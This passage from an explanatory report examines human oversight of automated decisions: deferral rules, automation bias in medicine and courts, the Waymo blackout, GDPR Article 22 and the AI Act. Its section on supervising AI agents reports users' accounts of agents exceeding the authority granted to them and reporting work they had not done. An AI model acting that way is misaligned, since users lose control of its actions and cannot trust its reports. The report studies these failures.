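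To make the agent as accurate as possible over the whole grid, a designer would have it choose the average of each column, which is 14, 12, 40 and 10. The shopper would keep row 3 and hand over the rest, and the team's average loss would be 54.5. But the agent never handles row 3, so the designer can leave that row out of the averages. The agent then chooses 5.33, 2.67, 40 and 0, and the team's average loss falls to 5.3. This second agent would do worse than the first if it worked alone on every row, with an average loss of about 268 instead of 202.

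An agency that bought the most accurate system might therefore get one that works poorly with its staff. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the difference between the two designs can be arbitrarily large. They also prove that finding the best design is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large problem. In their simulations, repeatedly retraining the agent on the cases people handed over often produced a good result, but not always the best one.

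These results come from mathematics and simulation, and they assume that the person knows when the machine does better. The experiments on algorithm aversion give reason to doubt that assumption. Greenwood and colleagues show how to include such biases in the model, but somebody would first have to measure them in the people who will use the system.

### Why calibration fails when conditions change

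Calibration describes how a machine performed on a particular set of cases. The machine's confidence can become wrong when the cases change, even if the program stays the same. Engineers call such a change *distribution shift*.

Suppose that 95 of every 100 past claimants with a certain income mismatch had undeclared work, and the other five mismatches came from payroll errors. The machine learns to report 95 percent confidence for this pattern. Then a large employer installs faulty software that reports some payments twice. For every 100 mismatches of the old kind, the agency now receives 19 more that are payroll errors. Only 95 of the 119 claimants, or about 80 percent, have undeclared work. The new mismatches look the same in the data as the old ones, so the machine still reports 95 percent. Although nobody has changed its settings, it is now overconfident, like the machine in the earlier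 example.

The agency could correct the machine's confidence if it knew the true explanation for enough of the new cases. But the machine keeps these claims because its confidence is high, so officers have to check some of them anyway. In a random sample of 50, they should find two or three mistakes if the confidence is right and about ten if accuracy has fallen to 80 percent.

Managers need to record the machine's original decisions, because reviewers' corrections can hide its mistakes. Azevedo (2026) calls this problem "masking" in *Minimal Oversight*. If a machine is right 67 percent of the time and reviewers catch 70 percent of its mistakes, the finished work is right about 90 percent of the time. A manager who sees only the finished work could conclude that the machine is ready to work alone.

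The machine also needs a mechanism for passing cases to a person. The EDPS warns that without one, a system may detect high uncertainty and still not hand over the case. The EDPS gives the example of Babylon Health, whose symptom checker was part of a service for patients of Britain's National Health Service. A 2018 report by the health care regulator described cases in which the checker missed serious conditions, including heart attacks.

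Driverless cars have had similar trouble with roadworks. If a car's software doesn't recognise a construction zone, the zone won't prompt it to request human help. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The company took corrective action, but in November three of its cars drove into a closed section of a freeway near San Francisco, and California barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

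### When many cases arrive at once

Waymo's cars can request help from remote assistance staff, who advise the car but don't drive it. The car can reject their advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That can be enough if the cars need help at different times.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution Waymo had introduced when it had far fewer cars. The blackout caused what Waymo called a "concentrated spike" in these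 requests, and cars waited in the road while a backlog built up.

City officials counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, probably misread this count when it described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, put the whole Bay Area fleet at just over 800, and many cars must therefore have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand, and SFCTA says that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires. Emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold trying to reach Waymo, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

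Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose ten people, each taking one minute per request, can answer 600 requests an hour. On a normal day 500 requests arrive each hour, and nobody waits long. If a blackout increases this to 900, there will be 300 unanswered requests after an hour, and the next car to request help will wait half an hour. The answers then arrive too late, even though the staff are as good as they were the day before. Delays can also cause further delays. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might need to free the cars in a particular order.

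In the deferral rule, waiting increases *h*, the cost of a review. If every minute in the queue costs €1, a 20-minute wait raises *h* from €2 to €22, and the threshold drops from 0.93 to 0.73. A machine with 80 percent confidence should then act without review, provided that a mistake costs only €100. If a mistake could kill someone, *C* is so large that the wait hardly changes the threshold. In that case the operator needs more reviewers, or a way for the car to leave traffic while it waits.

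Reviewers who can't take every case should start with those where they will make the most difference, which aren't necessarily those where the machine's confidence is lowest. At the original costs, review saves €3 on average in a case where the machine is right 60 percent of the time and the person 65 percent, but €11 where the figures are 85 and 98 percent. Waymo told the city that it was creating a system for prioritising operational problems. It also changed the cars' instructions, and according to Wang it can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars that come to a dark traffic light don't need to request help.

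That change should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions. Cummings wants more people available instead. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she called on the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup for catastrophic failures. Her proposal would cost more, since the extra staff would have little to do on most days. Many cars also got into difficulty together during a storm in November 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and that Waymo suspended its service.

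Outsiders cannot easily judge how many reviewers would be enough. In 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars needed human help, and all seven refused to say (*Remote Back Seat Operators*). Reviewers can also make mistakes. The same inquiry cites federal investigators' finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

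An unusual event can also make the machine less accurate, which increases the need for review just as reviewers become scarce. Azevedo gives a formula for the smallest share of a machine's output that people must check to reach a quality target:

*share to check = (target − machine's accuracy) ÷ ((1 − machine's accuracy) × share of mistakes the reviewer catches)*

If the target is 80 percent accuracy and reviewers catch 65 percent of mistakes, a machine that is 70 percent accurate needs checks on about half its output. If its accuracy falls to 55 percent, the share that needs checking rises to 85 percent. Azevedo has tested the theory only in simulations and a partly reconstructed workflow. The formula assumes that reviewers are no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, so an agency could manage with fewer checks if its machine passed wrong answers to reviewers more often than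 right ones.

### Deferral in breast cancer screening

Some of the largest medical trials of deferral have been in breast screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although only about six women in 1,000 have cancer. A machine could save them a lot of work by recognising images that are almost certainly normal. Images can also wait until the next day to be read, so a sudden rush of cases does less harm than it would on a city street.

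Overall accuracy is a poor guide in breast screening, because a program that called every mammogram normal would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Programs that read mammograms give each image a risk score, and the screening service decides what happens at each score.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, so the program never cleared a woman by itself. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44 percent lower reading workload and 29 percent more cancers detected in the AI group.

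Detecting more cancers is not always better, because some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore counted *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. Chance alone could easily produce that gap, so the reduction is not proven, although AusDoc's headline, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, presents it as fact. The researchers set out to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, and they succeeded.

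The evidence of improvement is better for *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening detects. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* reports a sensitivity of 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer received a correct negative result.

A Spanish trial went further and tested letting a program clear women without a radiologist. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) enrolled 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024 and applied two strategies to the same mammograms. In the first, the standard one, two radiologists read every image. In the second, the program classified low-risk images as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Every woman had the standard reading, so the researchers could compare the strategies without leaving anyone's screening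 to the program alone.

| | Swedish trial | Spanish trial |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two randomly assigned groups | Both strategies on the same women |
| Images with low scores | One radiologist | No radiologist |
| Images with high scores | Two radiologists | Two radiologists |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | 64% lower |
| Cancers detected | 29% more | 15% more |

The Spanish strategy raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it also recalled about 15 percent more women for further tests. The trial could not show that this increase stayed within the limit it had set. Allegretto notes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that a recall was about as likely as before to reveal a cancer.

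The machine sent nobody for further tests on the images it cleared, so the extra cancers and extra recalls must have come from the third of images that radiologists read with its help. Deferral reduced the radiologists' workload, while the AI support during reading probably explains the rise in detection. A hospital that adopted only deferral would probably not find more cancers. The detection figures also leave out any cancer that both strategies missed, which only later follow-up would reveal.

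Evidence from routine practice covers more women but is less conclusive. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises a German study of 463,094 women. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recalls hardly changed. Radiologists in that study chose when to use AI, so the two groups of images may have differed from the start.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, found that machine triage reduced initial readings by 44 to 70 percent and recalls by an average of 11 percent. Deferral therefore doesn't have to increase recalls, although they rose in the Spanish trial. The effect depends largely on where a service sets the threshold and what it does with the images above it.

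*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* illustrates the choice by modelling two workflows in which one radiologist, instead of two, would read some of the images. One would have cut the workload by 44 percent but missed one cancer that routine double reading found. The other would have cut it by 37 percent and missed no such cancers.

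## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Suppose the benefits agency's machine decides 1,000 claims and gets 20 of them wrong. An officer reviews every decision and catches half of the mistakes, which leaves 10. But he also wrongly overturns 3 percent of the 980 correct decisions, which adds about 29. His reviews therefore raise the number of errors from 20 to about 39.

For the general condition, let *m* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *s* the share of those mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that he wrongly overturns. If both kinds of error cost the same, review reduces errors only when

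*m × s > (1 − m) × f*

or, rearranged,

*s ÷ f > (1 − m) ÷ m*

In the example, the right-hand side is 980 ÷ 20 = 49. The officer is about 17 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one, which is far short of 49. To reach 49 while still catching only half of the mistakes, he would have to overturn no more than about 1 percent of the correct decisions.

The same officer would improve on a worse machine's results. If it got 100 of the 1,000 claims wrong, he would correct 50 errors and add 27, so the total would fall from 100 to 77. This is a reason to send him only the claims on which the machine is least reliable, as deferral does. With the original figures, review would be worthwhile only if the mistakes he corrects did about three times as much harm as the ones he adds, before counting the cost of his time.

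### People and machines together

Most experiments on the subject don't report *s* and *f*, but many report how accurate people and machines are separately and together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, like an officer who receives a recommendation.

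The comparison across tasks uses Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Combinations of people and machines did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). A drop of 0.23 would move an average performer down to about the 41st percentile.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the sample showed both patterns with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI.

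| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If an AI is right 73 percent of the time, the required ratio of *s* to *f* is 73 ÷ 27, or about 2.7. The participants exceeded that ratio with the birds but not with the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

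Newer evidence looks similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier sample. Across 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, and in those, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage. The agreement with the 2024 result is therefore reassuring, but the exact figure is less certain.

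Both comparisons are somewhat unfair to the combinations because they use the results to identify whether the person or the machine did better alone, while an agency has to choose between them beforehand. The averages also count all mistakes within a task equally, so they can't show whether a person prevents the rare disaster that an agency most wants to avoid. Still, they are evidence against the assumption that a person and a machine together must work better than either alone, which the EDPS includes in its 2025 list of flawed beliefs about oversight.

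### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) separated cases in which the machine was right from cases in which it was wrong, which averages mix together. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. It was right on all of the first 10, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the other 40.

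| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Expected overall, with 12 of 40 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column averages the two results, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70 percent, and only the most experienced group scored slightly higher. The less experienced readers corrected a fifth to a quarter of the wrong suggestions but also departed from about a fifth of the right ones.

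The experiment included no readings without advice, so it can't show how much of the drop the wrong suggestions caused. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the figures don't transfer directly to practice because the system was simulated.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. For the scans on which the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals whose accuracy fell below their unaided level when the AI was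 wrong.

Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, conducted between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

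The doctors with unchanged advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second group. Half of the second group's cases contained no planted error, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably about twice the average loss across all their cases.

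Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70 percent of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not that it is worse than no advice.

### Judges who override risk scores

Participants in an experiment know that no patient will suffer, so evidence from real decisions matters too. In many American courts, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see a risk score, which estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. They also receive a recommendation, which they can override.

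Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges' overrides of algorithmic recommendations in a large mid-Atlantic city. The data cover October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain high-risk defendants.

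A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if she chooses well, so Angelova and colleagues separated skill from leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated the misconduct that would have followed if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done outside, the researchers estimated it from comparable defendants whom other judges had released. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

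On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent beat it. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The better judges were no more experienced than the others, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the information in the algorithm's records in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. A few judges could recognise what Meehl called a broken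 leg, an unusual fact that justifies overriding the prediction, but many of the others overrode it when there was no such fact.

Experience helped the radiologists but not the judges. Kahneman and Klein's condition that people need feedback to develop expert intuition may explain this, since a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come to court.

The study covers one city and depends on estimates of behaviour that nobody observed, though several other methods gave similar results. Elsewhere, risk scores have often changed little. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research and conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and colleagues (2020) report what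 they believe was the first randomised trial of giving such scores to judges in real cases, and they found little overall effect on the judges' decisions. When a court mostly ignores the scores, it limits both the harm from wrong predictions and the benefit from correct ones.

### Reviewers who did correct the machine

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes some more encouraging cases. In one study, by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, workers used a risk score to help screen calls to a child welfare hotline. They were less likely to follow the algorithm when the score was a wrong estimate of the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

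At Georgia State University, an algorithm alerted advisers to students who might be in difficulty. Researchers there estimated that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions drew on information the algorithm lacked. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases. That is too many, since some patients received drugs they didn't need, but the clinicians still rejected most of the wrong diagnoses.

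In each of these cases the reviewer had something to compare with the machine's answer. The hotline worker had the caller's account, the adviser knew the student, and the clinician could read the trace. The better bail judges also relied on facts outside the algorithm's records. But the weaker judges had such facts too and used them badly, so a reviewer also needs to know which facts matter.

Reviewers may also need freedom to use their own judgement if they are to catch mistakes. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm's recommendations intervened least on the least accurate ones. Lee and colleagues take this as a warning about mechanical oversight that leaves little to discretion.

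Researchers ran an experiment at a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions season. They trained two models on slightly different past data to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. The models were equally accurate, but they put more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score did not noticeably improve an applicant's chances of admission, even when the two models disagreed widely.

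The officers therefore didn't let an arbitrary number determine their decisions, and they could also use essays, references and school records. It is unclear whether they corrected any mistakes, because admissions have no agreed right answer and an officer who never looked at the score would have produced the same result.

### Why mistakes get through

A reviewer of an accurate machine approves most of its decisions. If the machine makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 claims, the officer reads 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, and his attention fades. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whom the EDPS quotes, pointed out the irony that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety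 driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary, had been watching a television programme on her phone.

The machine's advice can lead even an attentive reviewer to look in the wrong place. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment that tracked readers' eyes. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71 to 39 percent. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so they gathered less evidence to weigh against the AI's advice.

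Reviewers can also be under pressure not to disagree with the machine. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but the EDPS describes heavy workloads, poor training and managers who discouraged or forbade changes because they feared questions from their superiors. Robodebt staff had targets for the number of debt notices, which gave them a reason not to look closely.

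Judges also seem to be influenced by the consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in Kentucky in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright's explanation is that a mistake does the judge less harm when the judge can point to the recommendation after a released defendant commits a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges presumably had no better information about defendants before the election than after it, so something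 else must have changed their willingness to disagree.

A reviewer may also share the organisation's aims too closely to object. The EDPS summarises an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

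Sometimes the reviewer, like the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado, has nothing to check the machine against. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. Bainbridge thought that someone monitoring a computer in real time can judge only whether the result seems acceptable, not whether the computer is following its rules correctly. Many wrong results seem acceptable. For example, an income of 1,400 euros is plausible for the woman who claimed housing benefit, and the officer will learn that it belongs to somebody else only if he looks outside the file.

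These explanations call for different remedies. Shorter shifts may help a tired officer, but they won't help one whose manager forbids overrides. Even an officer who is rested and free to override the machine can't correct an income figure without a payslip.

### Confidence displays, explanations and deciding first

Designers often try to help reviewers by showing how confident the machine is. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that this made no significant difference, on average, to how well people and AI performed together. A confidence display can direct the officer's attention to likely mistakes only if the machine tends to be less confident when it is wrong, which may not be true after a distribution shift.

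A more recent trial had better results with a different kind of signal. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 doctors trained in AI who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

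The traffic light averaged the judgements of three language models from different families, so the doctors received something close to a second opinion rather than ChatGPT's rating of its own answer. But the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may recognise a planted mistake more easily than one a model makes on its own, especially if all the models learned from similar texts. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them worked.

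Explanations have had mixed results. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI with explanations improved people's unaided performance more than AI without them, but they treat this as a lead for further research because the experiments also differed in other ways. An explanation can do harm when the machine is wrong. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations made their choices significantly less accurate.

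An explanation is most likely to help when the reviewer can check it. An officer who sees only "High risk, because of an income discrepancy" has a reason to agree, but he could check the discrepancy if he also had the two income figures, their sources and the employer's telephone number.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice keeps them from using it as their starting point. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, with 199 participants. Together the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an agency that let staff preference decide might choose a less effective one.

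An officer who decides before seeing the machine's answer also provides a second, independent judgement. Suppose the machine is right on 98 percent of claims and the officer, working alone, on 90 percent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 claims they will disagree on 116, and the machine will be right in 98 of those. If the officer's view always prevailed, errors would rise from the machine's 20 to 100. But if the agency phones the employer about each disagreement, and the call always reveals the right answer, the only errors left will be the two claims that both got wrong.

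An officer then has to judge all 1,000 claims, which uses up most of the time the machine was meant to save. The benefit is also smaller if the same misleading record leads both the officer and the machine to the wrong decision. Breast screening services already accept the extra work of having two radiologists read each image, and an agency might accept it for refusals but not for approvals.

Another design limits the errors a reviewer can introduce. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that offer a set of answers with a guaranteed probability, say 95 percent, of containing the right one. If the set holds a single answer, the machine decides. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, and for some tasks this makes the joint decisions more accurate. The restriction lowers *f* because the person can't replace a correct answer with one outside the set. But when the right answer isn't in the set,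 which is when an overseer would matter most, the person can't correct the machine.

Giving people and machines separate parts of the work avoids some of these problems. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had assigned subtasks in advance, too few for a firm result. In their 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better joint performance, but they did not show that it was the cause.

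### Supervising AI agents

A person supervising an AI agent reviews a stream of actions instead of a single decision, and the two kinds of error, approving a harmful action and refusing a harmless one, are rarely equally serious. Suppose a user must approve each of 1,000 actions an agent proposes on her computer, and two of them would each destroy a week's work. She stops one of those two and also refuses 3 percent of the harmless actions, or about 30. If both kinds of error counted equally, this review would fail badly. But if each needless refusal takes a minute, she loses half an hour and saves a week's work. Reading each action for ten seconds would add less than three hours.

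That calculation assumes she notices half of the harmful actions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that assumption. The researchers collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts in which users described an agent handling a task in a way they hadn't expected or wanted. The researchers sorted these failures into 23 kinds, such as exceeding the authority the user had granted, reporting work the agent had not done, and continuing without making progress.

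The researchers then presented the failures as concrete scenarios to 73 experienced users, who said which ones they had encountered, how serious each would be and how easy it would be to notice. The failures they considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. One of the most commonly encountered failures was an agent using time and computing power without making progress. The fewest participants had encountered an agent exposing sensitive information, though they could not have reported exposures that nobody discovered.

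One Reddit user said an agent strayed so often that they supervised most of its actions, and the job took several times longer than doing it alone. Such users may give up on agents, or they may stop checking and turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than its new users did.

Mittal and colleagues measured how easy people think failures are to notice, which may differ from how often they actually notice them. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to spot than participants who only thought it could happen did. They may have learned what to look for, or a failure may seem obvious to anyone who has had to fix the damage. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to plant known failures in an agent's work and count how many the users find, as the trials with doctors did for diagnoses.

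## What does the law ask of human reviewers?

An officer who approves three hundred refusals a day without opening a file does little to make them more accurate, but his approval can change which law applies to them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Refusing someone housing benefit has such effects. Article 22 applies if the refusal is generated and sent automatically, but not if an officer reads the system's recommendation and then actually makes the decision.

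An organisation may leave such a decision to a machine only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or the person has explicitly consented. A benefits agency would usually need such a law. Even then, the claimant must at least be able to give her own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Article 22 therefore has only two categories, whereas engineers distinguish ten levels of automation. Level 6 is hard to place. At this level, a refusal might go out unless an officer vetoes it within two days. An officer who never opened the file could have stopped the refusal, but he contributed nothing to the decision.

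### When is a score already the decision?

The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and supplies this score to banks. A woman called OQ in the court papers could not get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

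If the lender made the decision, as SCHUFA argued, then SCHUFA did not owe OQ an explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. An administrative court in Wiesbaden therefore asked the EU's highest court whether calculating the score could itself count as a decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA did this automatically, so the remaining question was whether the score significantly affected OQ. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The score therefore played a "determining role", and calculating it was already a decision,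 even if a bank employee signed the refusal. The Court warned that under a narrower interpretation, organisations could get around Article 22 by having one calculate the score and another act on it.

Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, even if the person does not object. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided an exception, because the relevant provision regulated only how companies use scores, not how they calculate them.

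A 2023 comment on Verfassungsblog, a legal scholarship site, notes that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score might fall outside Article 22 if lenders treated it as one factor among several. The Court set no percentage at which a score becomes decisive. The scorer and the lender were also separate companies, so the case does not settle what happens when the machine and the officer belong to the same agency.

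### Approval without real review

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), technology policy researcher Ben Wagner examines *quasi-automation*, in which a person merely rubber-stamps the machine's decision. His examples are self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and content moderation on social media. He objects that rules written for purely automated decisions may no longer apply once a person has a nominal part in the decision.

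Europe's data protection authorities had tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018. They wrote that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Counting how often officers agree with the machine can mislead a regulator who is looking for token gestures. Suppose the machine recommends 200 refusals and 10 of them are wrong. An officer who corrects all 10 still follows the machine in 95 percent of cases, and one who approves everything follows it in 100 percent. The machine's recommendation leads to a refusal "in almost all cases" with either officer. To tell them apart, the regulator would have to find the wrong recommendations, or plant some, and see what each officer did. It would also help to know whether the officers ever looked at anything outside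 the file.

### The AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has more detailed rules on oversight, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many of the systems that authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, and that companies use in recruitment and lending. The Act separates the duties of the *provider*, which develops a system, from those of the *deployer*, which uses it.

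Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
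- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

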